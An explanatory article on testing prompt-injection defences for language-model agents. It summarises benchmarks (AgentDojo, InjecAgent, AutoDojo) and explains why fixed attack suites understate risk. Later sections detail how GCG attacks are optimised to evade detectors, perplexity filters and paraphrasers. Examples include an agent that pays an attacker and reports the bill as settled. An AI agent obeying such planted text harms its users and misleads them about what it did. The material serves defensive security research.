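# Adaptive white-box testing of language-model agents' defences, and why fixed tests overstate robustness

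## What is being tested when an agent's defences are attacked?

A language-model agent is a language model that acts through tools, which are software functions that let it read email, search files, send messages or make payments. Because an agent reads text written by strangers and can take actions with real consequences, anyone who can get text in front of it may be able to misuse it. Developers add defences against such misuse, and testers known as red teams attack those defences to find out how much protection they give.

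In adaptive white-box testing, testers design attacks for the specific defence being tested. They also have access to the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine its output. Much published testing is weaker because developers run a fixed list of existing attack texts and report the share that worked. The choice of test greatly changes the result. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve published defences with methods fitted to each. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, though the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them.

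### The agent loop and a poisoned bill

Suppose an assistant has access to its user's bank account, and the user asks it to pay the bill in a certain file. Someone has planted a sentence in the bill telling the assistant to pay a different account from the one printed on it. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses the same bill-paying task in a simulated bank, and one of its attackers tries to move money to another account.

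The model inside the assistant cannot open the file or move the money. It only produces text, and an ordinary program around it does the rest. A developer guide, Anthropic's *How tool use works*, describes the cycle, which for the bill runs like this:

1. The application sends the model the user's request and a description of the available tools, among them one for reading files and one for sending money.
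2. The model outputs a structured request to read the bill.
3. The application opens the file and adds its contents to the conversation: the payee, the amount and the planted sentence.
4. The model receives the whole conversation again and outputs a request to send money, with an account number filled in.
5. The application makes the payment and adds the result to the conversation, and the model tells the user that the bill is paid.

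The attack succeeds or fails at step 4. Without further safeguards, the application will carry out any well-formed payment request, whatever account number it contains. The attacker only has to write something in a document and doesn't need to break into the bank or the user's computer.

A model may act on a sentence in a bill because everything it receives, including the developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of the file, arrives as one sequence of tokens (the word fragments that language models process). Developers put tags around each part to mark where it came from, and train models to give the parts different authority. A model should use text with a tool tag as information and never follow it as an instruction. But Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that tags only weakly determine which role a model assigns to text.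 They trained classifiers on models' internal states to detect which tag enclosed a piece of text, then applied them to injected text. The classifiers identified the role that the text imitated, even when the tag marked a different one. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attack succeeded 2% of the time where this confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest.

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never interprets the user's input as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that current language models allow no such cure, because they have no separate category of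 "data" to enforce and only predict the next token from all the text so far. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully fixed, and that designers should plan for attacks that get through. This is a judgement about how today's models work, not a proof, but it explains why developers combine partial defences.

### Indirect prompt injection and jailbreaks

The poisoned bill is an example of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in content that an agent reads, to make it act against its user's wishes. In a jailbreak, by contrast, the user is the attacker and writes an input that gets the model to break its developer's rules, for instance by explaining how to make a weapon. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* distinguishes the two by who is attacking, since an injection comes from a third party rather than the user or the AI. People mix up the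 terms often enough that the programmer Simon Willison complained about it in a blog post (Willison, 2024).

One reason the difference matters for testing is that it changes what the judge, meaning the person, program or model that rules on whether an attack succeeded, has to decide. After a jailbreak attempt, the judge must decide whether a piece of writing is harmful enough to count, and two judges may disagree. After the bill attack, the judge only has to check whether money went to the wrong account. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, give this as a reason why injection tests can be more precise.

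The attacker's position also differs. A jailbreaker writes the whole message and reads the whole reply, whereas someone who poisons a bill controls part of one document and may not know how the user will phrase the request. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) build these limits into their tests in *AutoDojo*. Their attacker plants one text that has to work across different user requests, and learns only whether the money arrived.

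The planted text does not have to look like a command. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email that outside researchers used against ChatGPT in 2025. The email read like a routine follow-up about a company restructuring and asked the reader's assistant to submit an employee's details to a supposed compliance system. The attack worked in half of the tests that used one particular user request.

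### Four families of defence

**Prompt wording** defences change the text around the untrusted content. A developer can put markers around every tool result and tell the model to ignore instructions between them. The developer can also repeat the user's request after the result, which is called sandwiching. With both, the assistant would receive the bill inside markers, followed by a reminder that the user wants it paid.

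**Filters** check content before the model acts on it, and block or remove whatever looks like an injection. Zhan and colleagues tested three different designs: a small classifier trained on known injections, a language model that answers "yes" or "no" when asked whether a text contains an attack, and a perplexity filter, which flags text that is improbable as ordinary language. The perplexity filter targets the gibberish that some automated attacks produce, so it would not flag a politely worded request to use a new account number.

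**Training** changes the model itself. Developers fine-tune it on examples of attacks paired with the right behaviour, so that it continues with the user's task when it encounters a similar attack.

**Limits on actions** sit outside the model and restrict which tool calls or data flows the application allows, whatever the model outputs. Papers often call these defences "system-level", but Ma and colleagues also use that label for some methods that train a model to ignore instructions in its data.

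The bill is a difficult case for limits on actions. Debenedetti and colleagues tried a simple version, a tool filter, in which the model must choose the tools it needs before it reads anything untrusted. An agent asked to summarise some emails would choose only the tool for reading them, so an injection could not make it send one. With GPT-4o as the agent's model, this cut the attacker's success rate to 7.5%. To pay a bill, however, the agent needs the payment tool, which is the same tool the thief needs. In 17% of the test cases, the tools for the user's task were also enough for the attack. A stricter rule might accept account numbers only from the user. That would stop the theft, but the real payee's number is also in the file, so the rule would block the legitimate payment too unless the assistant asked the user to confirm.

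### What the attacker knows and can reach

A test result means little without a threat model, which states the attacker's goals, knowledge, access and budget. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. An attacker with black-box access can send inputs and see the final output. At the second level, which is still black-box, the attacker also sees the probabilities that the model gives to each possible next token, known as output scores. White-box access adds the model's weights, internal states and gradients.

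An attacker with more access to the model can learn more from a failed attempt. Suppose a sentence planted in a bill fails to make an assistant pay the wrong account. An attacker who sees only the output learns that the attempt failed and has to guess what to change. An attacker who also sees the model's token probabilities might notice that a new wording raised the probability of the wrong account number from one in a million to one in a thousand. The payment still went to the right account, but the attacker now knows which wording to build on. An attacker with the weights can also use gradients to estimate which replacement tokens would raise that probability, and concentrate on those changes. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a widely used white-box algorithm, improves an attack text in this way, one token at a time.

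"White-box" describes what attackers can inspect, while "adaptive" means that they designed or optimised the attack against the particular defence under test. An attack can be either one without the other.

Ma and colleagues test an adaptive attacker with minimal black-box access. It has no weights or scores and does not know which defence is running. A language model proposes an injection, the testers try it on the defended agent, and the model revises it based on how many times it worked. On an agent running GPT-4o-mini, the filter PIGuard blocked all of the benchmark's fixed attacks, but six rounds of this process raised the success rate from 0% to 28%.

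A tester can also have access to a model's weights but ignore the defence. For example, a researcher might use the gradients of the model inside an assistant to run GCG, as though the assistant had no filter. The filter may catch the resulting gibberish, but the researcher hasn't tried to fool it. Nasr and colleagues criticise defence papers for running generic algorithms from earlier work unchanged in this way. Zhan and colleagues' attacks, by contrast, were both white-box and adaptive. They had full access to the agent and the defence, and when a defence used a detector, they optimised the text to fool both the detector and the agent.

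NIST (2025), the US standards institute, includes adaptive attacks in the white-box category of its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. This fits the common case in which testers know everything about the system and use that knowledge, but it leaves no obvious place for a black-box attacker who adapts by trial and error. It could also lead a reader to assume that testers with access to the weights always took the defence into account.

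### Attack success rate and utility

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacks that the judge counts as successful. Anyone reporting an ASR needs to state whether it is a share of attempts or of attacked tasks. If an attacker tries ten versions of the planted sentence on one bill and one works, the ASR is 10% of attempts but 100% of attacked tasks.

Utility is how well the defended agent still does its legitimate work. Debenedetti and colleagues measure it with no attack present (benign utility) and with an injection in place (utility under attack). Under attack, the agent must complete the user's task without any side effect that the attacker wanted. For a single poisoned bill, the possible outcomes score as follows.

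| What the agent does | Does the attack succeed? | Does the user's task count as solved? |
|---|---|---|
| Pays only the bill | No | Yes |
| Pays the bill and the attacker | Yes | No |
| Pays only the attacker | Yes | No |
| Pays nobody | No | No |

A defence that makes the agent refuse every request always falls in the bottom row. Its ASR is 0%, the best possible score, but the assistant is useless. Real defences can also make an agent less useful. In tests by Ma and colleagues, PIGuard and another filter, ProtectAI, did well against fixed attacks but cut the share of ordinary tasks completed by a quarter to a half, because they also removed harmless content that the agent needed.

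An incompetent agent can look secure for much the same reason. Debenedetti and colleagues compared models from 2024 and found that the more capable ones tended to be easier to attack. The weaker ones often fell for the injection but then failed to carry out the attacker's task.

### AgentDojo and InjecAgent

AgentDojo is one of two test environments that recur throughout this research. It simulates four settings, which are an office workspace, Slack messaging, a travel agency and a bank. A user task is a request in plain language, such as paying a bill. An injection task is an attacker's goal, and the injected text goes where an outsider could plausibly write, such as in an email or on a web page. AgentDojo pairs every user task with every injection task in the same setting. The bank has 16 user tasks and 9 injection tasks, which makes 144 cases. The first version had 629 cases across all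 four settings, and by 2026 the total had passed 900, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

In each case the agent runs its whole loop, and its tool calls change the simulated accounts. A short program then checks whether the attacker achieved their goal, for instance by looking for the payment. The designers avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

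*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) uses a simpler test. It combines 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions to make 1,054 cases. The test assumes that the agent has already called the right tool, gives it a prepared result containing the injection, and records what it does next. Thirty of the attacker instructions aim to cause direct harm, such as an unauthorised transfer, and the attack succeeds if the agent's next action is to call the harmful tool. The other 32 aim to steal data, and the attack succeeds only if the agent fetches the private information, which GPT-4 makes up, and then sends it off. The test stops there, so it doesn't measure whether the agent would have finished the user's task.

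Zhan and colleagues also report two versions of the ASR, one that counts all outputs and one that excludes invalid ones, such as outputs in the wrong format. By the second version, 24% of the attacks on an agent based on GPT-4 succeeded, and 47% succeeded once the researchers put a fixed, emphatic preamble before each instruction.

That preamble was the same for every case and every agent. AgentDojo also comes with ready-made attack texts, although its designers meant other researchers to add attacks aimed at new defences. According to Ma and colleagues, most defence papers have used only the benchmarks' fixed texts.

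## Why does a low score against fixed attacks say so little?

Testing with fixed texts measures how often those particular texts work on the defended agent. *AutoPI* (2026) points out that an attacker who adapts isn't limited to them.

### An average and a maximum

Call a user request paired with an attacker's goal a task, and let $s(x,t)$ be the probability that attack text $x$ succeeds on task $t$ against the defended agent. A static suite $S$ contains $n$ texts, and the developer tries each of them on the $m$ tasks in a set $T$. The static ASR is the average over all these attempts:

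$$\text{ASR}_{\text{static}} = \frac{1}{nm}\sum_{x \in S}\sum_{t \in T} s(x,t)$$

The attacker needs only one good text. If $A$ is the set of all texts that the threat model allows, the agent's vulnerability is the success rate of the best text in $A$:

$$V = \max_{x \in A}\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{t \in T} s(x,t)$$

An average is never higher than its largest member, so the static ASR can't exceed the success rate of the best text in the suite. The suite is also part of $A$, so the best text in $A$ does at least as well as the best text in the suite. Together these give

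$$\text{ASR}_{\text{static}} \;\le\; \max_{x \in S}\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{t \in T} s(x,t) \;\le\; V$$

The static score is therefore a lower bound on vulnerability, if both are measured on the same tasks with the same judge. A high score shows that the agent is vulnerable, but a score of 2% is compatible with a true vulnerability anywhere from 2% to 100%. If the attacker can write a separate text for each task, the true vulnerability may be higher than $V$.

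Suppose a developer tries 20 known attack texts on 50 tasks and all 1,000 attempts fail. The static ASR is 0%. An attacker then finds a new wording that succeeds on 30 of the 50 tasks, so the vulnerability is at least 60%. Even if the developer adds this text to the suite, the average only rises to 2.9% (30 successes in 1,050 attempts). With 200 failing texts instead of 20, it would be 0.3%. Reporting the best text's success rate instead of the average would keep the failed texts from hiding the successful one, but it still wouldn't show how well texts outside the suite work.

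Researchers had already met this problem with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a machine-learning model err. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, argued that the real goal is to perform well on worst-case inputs, and that common attacks measure only a stand-in for this. A model can score well against an attack merely because the inputs that fool it are hard for that attack to find. When they switched to attacks that don't need gradients, the accuracy of several recent defences fell to near zero. *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2021) gives the extreme example of a classifier with a measured risk of 0 and a true risk of 1.

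An adaptive test also gives only a lower bound, because no search covers all of $A$. *RAISED* (2026) presents a method for training models to resist injections and tests it with an adaptive attack. In most configurations the attack never earned any reward, so it had nothing to learn from. The paper does not treat this as evidence for the defence, and claims robustness only against static injections.

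### Defences that fit the benchmark's wording

A defence can get a low static score by recognising the style of the benchmark's texts. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) points out that the attack examples in many training sets come late in the prompt, contain particular strings or cover only a few topics. A model trained on these examples can learn to reject anything with those features, including harmless text, and an attacker can write attacks without them.

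Ma and colleagues traced how this happened when a poisoned bill was screened by PIGuard, a filter that scores each sentence and removes the suspicious ones. The benchmark's fixed text is a tagged message that addresses the assistant and tells it to send money. PIGuard removed nearly all of it, and the attack failed. The adaptive version looked like part of the bill. It listed the attacker's account as the payee, with a small fee due, and included a notice that the payment details had changed. No sentence read as an instruction to an AI, so PIGuard let the whole bill through. The agent paid the attacker and told the user the bill was settled.

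### A single easy goal

The attacker's goal can also make a test too easy to pass. The defences StruQ and SecAlign fine-tune a model to follow only the instructions in the designated part of its prompt. Their developers tested them mainly with one injected request, to print the word "Hacked". Handwritten attacks almost never succeeded, and even GCG had a success rate of only 0.04 against StruQ and 0 against SecAlign.

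Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, repeated the test with more varied goals. They drew these from seven language tasks, such as spam detection and summarisation, and from a set of multiple-choice questions. They scored the quality of the model's answers to the attacker's tasks from 0 to 1 and took the average. For tasks with a single right answer, this average equals the ASR. The table shows the results for GCG.

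| Defence | Developers' test, mainly one goal | Varied goals (language tasks / multiple choice) | Varied goals, attack fitted to the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| StruQ | 0.04 | 0.80 / 0.88 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| SecAlign | 0 | 0.24 / 0.72 | 0.46 / 0.88 |

Most of StruQ's apparent protection disappeared before Jia and colleagues tailored any attack to it. GCG is slow, and they ran it on only 50 language-task cases and 25 multiple-choice cases, so the values are rough. But the difference between 0.04 and 0.80 is far too large to be explained by the small sample.

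The attacks in the last column use knowledge of how the defences work. Both defences use special tokens to mark where instructions and data begin, and remove those tokens from untrusted data. The attacks instead used the ordinary tokens that the model represents most similarly to the special ones. This helped GCG, but it made a handwritten attack on SecAlign weaker than the generic version, lowering its score from 0.06 to 0.04 on the language tasks. Jia and colleagues suspect that the longer text confused the model.

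Other defences in the study did badly for different reasons. GPT-4o-mini was trained to rank instructions by authority, but an existing handwritten attack, without any adaptation, scored 0.68 against it on the language tasks and 0.75 on the multiple-choice questions. Attention Tracker, which detects injections from a model's attention patterns, caught all the fixed attacks on the language tasks. It missed 66% of attacks after GCG optimised a short passage placed before the injected request, and every attack it missed also made the model do the attacker's task.

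### Low scores that owe little to the defence

Newer models often ignore the old attack texts even without a defence. Ma and colleagues found that AgentDojo's fixed text succeeded in 0.3% of cases against an undefended agent running Claude Haiku 4.5. Almost any defence added to this agent will have a static ASR near zero, even if it does nothing. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) describes frontier models as having saturated the static injection benchmarks since autumn 2025, which means the benchmarks can no longer separate good defences from useless ones.

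*ceLLMate* (2025), which presents a sandbox for agents that use a web browser, found that the fixed attacks in WASP, a benchmark for such agents, were too weak to test the sandbox. It replaced the agent with scripts that directly carried out the attacker's actions, as if an injection had already taken full control. This tests whether the sandbox blocks those actions, regardless of the model's own resistance to injection.

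An agent that can't do much is also hard to exploit, as Debenedetti and colleagues saw with the weaker models of 2024. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) warns that an agent may seem to resist a WASP injection only because following it takes too much work. The paper therefore adds an easier goal that only requires the agent to click a link. WASP partly checks for this problem by using two success rates. As *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) explains, one counts the agents that an injection diverts at any point, and the other counts those that finish the attacker's task. A high first rate and a low second rate suggest that agents followed the injection but weren't capable of finishing the task.

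Ma and colleagues left AgentDojo's office workspace out of their tests for a similar reason. In preliminary runs, agents completed neither the user's task nor the attacker's in 52.9% of the workspace cases, all of which would have counted as failed attacks.

A defence can itself cause this kind of incapacity. On AgentDyn, a second benchmark with more open-ended tasks, the filter ProtectAI reduced the static ASR on a GPT-4o-mini agent from 51% to 8%, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 47% to 2%.

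### How AutoDojo adapts an injection

AutoDojo replaces the fixed text with a search by a black-box attacker, who learns only how many times each planted text worked. Ma and colleagues start with existing injections, including the benchmark's own, and rank them by how often they succeed against the defended agent. The search then repeats three steps:

1. **Diagnosis.** A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reads the five best attempts and proposes reasons why they worked or failed. It also guesses which kind of defence is present, using general knowledge of the published families.
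2. **Generation.** The same model writes one new injection. It may change one element of a good attempt, combine two attempts or try another style, such as a record that matches the surrounding document. If one approach stops improving, it has to switch.
3. **Feedback.** The testers place the new text in the document, run the agent on every user task that reads that document, and count the successes. The text and its score join the ranking.

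After six rounds, the search returns the best text it has produced. Ma and colleagues ran the search against ten defences: two that change the prompt's wording, four filters and four that they class as system-level. Their main tests used five models and 389 cases from AgentDojo's bank, Slack and travel settings. The table gives the results for the prompt defences and filters on two of the models. Each attack success rate (ASR) is a share of attacked cases, with the result for the fixed text before the arrow and the result for AutoDojo's text after it.

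| Defence | GPT-4o-mini: ASR | Gemini 2.5 Flash: ASR | GPT-4o-mini: ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% → 52.4% | 50.4% → 34.7% | 66.7% |
| Reminder to ignore instructions in data | 39.3% → 40.4% | 45.0% → 29.6% | 68.4% |
| Markers around data | 51.7% → 46.8% | 54.5% → 36.2% | 59.6% |
| PromptGuard | 54.2% → 49.4% | 41.9% → 30.1% | 63.2% |
| PIGuard | 0.0% → 28.0% | 0.0% → 4.6% | 43.9% |
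| ProtectAI | 7.2% → 15.4% | 4.6% → 6.4% | 47.4% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% → 33.4% | 14.4% → 26.5% | 64.9% |

The prompt defences and PromptGuard were weak against both kinds of attack. The other three filters looked much better against the fixed text, but AutoDojo raised the ASR against all three. The defences that limit actions mostly held up better. For instance, AutoDojo's ASR against CaMeL and Progent never exceeded 8% in these tests.

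In several rows the adaptive score is lower than the fixed one because AutoDojo must return a new text, even if one of the texts it started with worked better. Blunt commands often work best on agents with little protection, and AutoDojo's texts are subtler. A real attacker could use whichever text did better, so the higher figure in each pair is the better estimate of the risk.

The search takes only a few rounds. Against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, two rounds gave an attack success rate of 26%, and twelve rounds raised it only to 31%. The rate fell from 28% to 23% when Ma and colleagues also gave the attacker PIGuard's scores and the reason for each failure. With that feedback, the attacking model optimised its texts mainly for getting past the filter, and they became less effective at directing the agent.

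Stronger models were much harder to attack. On Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence, AutoDojo raised the ASR only from 0.3% to 1.8%. DeepSeek-v4-Pro, a more capable model that Ma and colleagues tested separately, also resisted most fixed attacks without a defence. Adding PIGuard cut the fixed attacks' ASR on that model to zero, but AutoDojo then reached 8.2%, more than the fixed attacks had achieved with no filter. Ma and colleagues ran each test once and give no confidence intervals, so differences of a point or two mean little.

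### Requests that leave more to the agent

An average over tasks also does not show which users are at risk. Ma and colleagues sorted the user tasks by how much each request leaves to outside content. Some requests specify everything, such as a change of address that includes the new address. Others name the action but leave the details to a document, such as a request to pay a bill. The vaguest leave even the action open, such as a request to do everything on an online to-do list.

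With PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, the fixed text failed on all three kinds of request. AutoDojo succeeded in 17% of cases when the request was fully specified, 31% when it left details open and 54% when it left the action open. The order was the same for ProtectAI and DataFilter. If the user has already asked the agent to do whatever a page says, an injection can pass as ordinary content without sounding like a command.

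The 54% comes from only 24 cases built from four user tasks. The pattern also appeared in two of AgentDyn's three settings. In the third, everyday errands, the undefended GPT-4o-mini agent was highly vulnerable regardless of how precise the request was. Still, handling vague requests is a large part of why people want agents, so a benchmark made mostly of precise requests will tend to understate the risk.

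### A comparison that includes a trained defence

None of the ten defences in AutoDojo's tests retrains the agent's own model. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested one that does, Meta-SecAlign, along with six other existing defences, before presenting their own. They ran five fixed attacks and six adaptive black-box attacks from earlier research on two small open models. For each defence they took the highest ASR among the fixed attacks and the highest among the adaptive ones, which avoids averaging over weak texts.

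On Qwen3-4B, the average of these highest rates rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, it rose by 11.5 points. The defences with the best scores against fixed attacks had some of the largest increases. On Qwen3-4B, PIGuard went from 6% to 50% and Meta-SecAlign from 5% to 25%, while sandwiching rose only from 26% to 28%. A developer relying on the fixed tests would have chosen PIGuard over sandwiching, even though sandwiching did better against adaptive attacks.

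However, these increases overstate the effect of adapting. He and colleagues ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases but had the resources to run the adaptive ones on only 40, which they chose from cases where a simple fixed attack had already worked on the undefended model. The undefended Qwen3-4B agent's highest ASR also rose, from 46% to 58%, although there was no defence to adapt to, which gives an idea of how much this selection matters. PIGuard's increase of 44 points is much too large to explain this way, but sandwiching's increase of two points may not be an effect of adapting.

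He and colleagues argue that the defences all judge whether a retrieved text looks or behaves like a known injection, and an attacker can rewrite that text freely. None checks whether the agent's next action follows from the user's request, which the attacker can't change. This fits PIGuard's failure on the poisoned bill. *MetaPI* (2026) adds evidence from a newer model, DeepSeek-v4-Flash. Several defences with near-zero attack success rates on AgentDojo, including Meta-SecAlign, fell short under its adaptive attacks, and no defence kept the agent both secure and useful.

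### The first attempt and the fifteenth

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, introduces a benchmark that measures how much an attacker gains by learning from failures. It has 21 scenarios. In one, a language model decides which conference papers to accept, and the attacker writes an author's reply to the reviewers. The attacker is also a language model and gets up to 15 attempts. It remembers its earlier attempts and the defending model's responses, while the defending model starts fresh each time.

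Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles, in 945 contests altogether. The table shows the share of contests that the attacker had won by each round.

| Defending model | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 10 | Round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 4.1% | 7.3% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 3.8% | 6.7% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 7.3% | 13.0% | 16.8% |

The overall rate was still rising when the contests ended. (The conference abstract by Jain and colleagues gives a range of 8.3% to 19.0% after 15 rounds, which the full paper revises to the figures above.)

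An attacker with 15 attempts has more chances than an attacker with one, even if it learns nothing between them. To separate the effect of learning from that of extra attempts, Jain and colleagues ran three scenarios with an attacker that also had 15 attempts but could not see its earlier ones or the replies. It won none of 36 contests, while the attacker with a memory won 13, so the gain came mostly from learning. In two of the 13, the defending model had approved code that the attacker had already repaired, so 11 may be the fairer count.

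The models in this benchmark produce text and have no tools, so the results cover their decisions and disclosures rather than completed actions. Results also differ widely between scenarios, which the totals don't show. When the defending model had to protect a previous user's password, Claude Opus 4.6 lost 9 of 15 contests and the other two models lost one each. In the conference scenario, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 8 of 15 and the others lost none. The same differences appeared in larger follow-up runs.

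Jain and colleagues also saved the inputs from 62 successful attacks and replayed them unchanged. The replays worked 67% of the time against the model originally attacked, but only 12% of the time against the other two models. Inputs that had succeeded against GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro in 26 of 36 trials, while those that had succeeded against Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114. A fixed test suite built from attacks on one model can therefore make another look secure, even though an attacker who adapts to the second model would still get through.

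## How is an attack fitted to one defence when the tester has the weights?

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) measures how close a failed attack came to working and searches for a text that comes closer. To fit the attack to a defence, the tester changes what GCG measures.

### Improving a text one token at a time

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced GCG to jailbreak chatbots, but it can also be used on a poisoned bill. The attacker adds about 20 filler tokens after the planted sentence, and GCG changes them one at a time:

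1. The tester chooses a target output, which is what the agent would start to write if the attack were working. For the bill, this could be the start of a request to pay the attacker's account.
2. The tester runs the model on the whole conversation, including the filler, and computes the loss, a number that falls as the target becomes more probable.
3. The tester uses gradients to estimate how much each possible token swap would lower the loss, and shortlists the 256 most promising tokens for each of the 20 positions.
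4. From these 5,120 swaps, the tester picks 512 at random and runs the model on each changed text to find its exact loss.
5. The changed text with the lowest loss replaces the current one.
6. The tester repeats steps 2 to 5, typically 500 times, and keeps the best text found.

Write $S$ for the filler, $C(S)$ for everything the model receives once the filler is in place, and $y_1,\dots,y_H$ for the tokens of the target. The loss is

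$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}}(S) = -\log p(y_1,\dots,y_H \mid C(S)) = -\sum_{i=1}^{H}\log p(y_i \mid C(S),\, y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})$$

With natural logarithms, the loss is 13.8 for a target with a probability of one in a million, 6.9 for one in a thousand and 0.2 for 80%.

Gradients only help to make the shortlist, because they poorly predict the effect of any single swap. They describe how the loss responds to tiny changes in the input, but replacing a token is a large change. Computing the loss for every swap would take too long. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 20 positions, that would take about 640,000 evaluations at each step, while an entire GCG run of 500 steps, with 512 evaluations each, needs only 256,000.

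Each text still takes a lot of computing. Zhan and colleagues needed about 30 minutes per text on an A100, a data-centre GPU. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025), a search of only 100 steps took 11 minutes per prompt.

An attack's success can depend on where the search tries swaps. AutoPrompt, an earlier method, picks one position at each step and tests swaps only there, while GCG compares swaps at all positions. When Zou and colleagues tried to make the small model Vicuna-7B output exact strings, AutoPrompt succeeded 25% of the time and GCG 88%, with the same number of evaluations per step.

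The choice of target also matters. For jailbreaks, Zou and colleagues used a short opening that agrees to the request and repeats it, since a model that has begun to comply tends to continue. They didn't target "Sure" alone, because a filler telling the model to forget the request and tell a joke could also produce that word.

An agent has to call a tool, but the call itself is a difficult target because it is long and a single wrong character can break it. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* had more success with a plain sentence in which the agent announces that it will do what the attacker wants. In models that reason at length before answering, the target may come after more than a thousand tokens of reasoning, so *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) places it at the start of the reasoning.

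### A different objective for each kind of defence

Zhan and colleagues fitted attacks to eight defences. For four of these defences, the attack needed no new objective. Three of the four change the prompt by adding a warning, putting markers around the tool result or repeating the user's request after it. The tester includes the same changes in $C(S)$, so GCG searches for filler that works despite them. The fourth, adversarial fine-tuning, retrains the agent's model on attacks it had resisted, so the tester runs GCG on the retrained weights.

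**Detectors** require a second objective, because the text has to control the agent and also look harmless to the detector. Let $D(S)$, the detection loss, be the negative logarithm of the probability that the detector classes the text as harmless. The tester then minimises a joint loss, which is a weighted sum of the two:

$$J(S) = w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}}(S) + (1-w)\,D(S)$$

Zhan and colleagues set $w$ to 0.5, which gives both parts equal weight. The following invented candidates show how this changes the choice.

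| Candidate | Attack loss | Detection loss | Joint loss | Probability of target | Probability of "harmless" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 3.0 | 1.6 | 82% | 5% |
| B | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 | 41% | 67% |
| C | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.475 | 95% | 41% |

If A and B were the only candidates, ordinary GCG would keep A, which the detector would almost certainly catch. A search using the joint loss would keep B, which controls the agent less reliably but gets past a detector that flags anything it scores as less than 50% likely to be harmless.

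Candidate C has the lowest joint loss of the three, but the same detector would flag it. A very low attack loss can offset a detection loss that is still too high, so the tester also has to check candidates against the detector's threshold.

Adding the losses together works directly only if the agent and the detector split text into the same tokens. The tokens matched for the detector that asks a language model for a yes or no, because Zhan and colleagues used the agent's own model for it. Their other detector was a small classifier with a different vocabulary, so they alternated between steps to improve the attack and steps to evade the classifier.

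Researchers use the same idea against jailbreak detectors. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) adds a penalty for each detector to the GCG loss and reports that adaptive attacks cut detection to near zero. But several objectives can interfere with each other, as *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) warns in an attack on the JBShield detector. JBShield measures two features of a model's internal state and flags a prompt only if both are high. Lowering either one may be enough to evade detection, so trying to lower both can make the search harder for no benefit. The model may also still refuse a prompt that evades the detector.

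**Perplexity filters** catch most of the gibberish that GCG produces, so Zhan and colleagues switched to AutoDAN, which writes the filler from left to right and chooses tokens that both advance the attack and form readable text. A different attack, also called AutoDAN, evolves whole texts by mutation and selection, but Zhan and colleagues could not get it to work well on agents. They suspect that agents' long conversations would require a much longer filler.

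**Paraphrasing** has a second model rewrite outside content before the agent reads it. An optimised filler depends on its exact tokens, so rewording usually ruins it. The attack on this defence has two stages:

1. The tester optimises a first string that makes the agent obey when it appears beside the planted instruction. This stage ignores the paraphraser.
2. The tester then optimises a second string that makes the paraphraser output the first string and the instruction unchanged. The second string can disappear in the process, because the agent never needs to see it.

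On one of the agents, the first string had only 5 tokens, while the second had 150 and took up to 2,000 steps.

### The test on two agents

Zhan and colleagues sampled 100 cases from InjecAgent, half aimed at direct harm and half at stealing data. One agent ran on Vicuna-7B, with a prompt telling it to write out a thought before each action. The other ran on Llama3-8B, which its developers had trained to call tools. The researchers tested all eight defences on the Vicuna agent, but left out the markers and the repeated request on the Llama agent because its conversation format already separates tool results from everything else.

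That makes 14 combinations of agent and defence, with 100 cases each. At half an hour per text, the attacks would take about 700 GPU hours, which is why researchers rarely run white-box attacks on a full benchmark.

Without any defence, the benchmark's plain injections succeeded in 56% of cases on the Vicuna agent and 9% on the Llama agent. Most defences lowered these rates, and adversarial fine-tuning reduced the Vicuna agent's rate to 12%. The fitted attacks succeeded in more than 50% of cases against every defence on both agents.

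The classifier flagged 61% of the plain injections, but only 1% of the optimised texts aimed at the Vicuna agent and 10% of those aimed at the Llama agent. Because few optimised attacks were caught, those that still failed against this defence mostly failed to control the agent.

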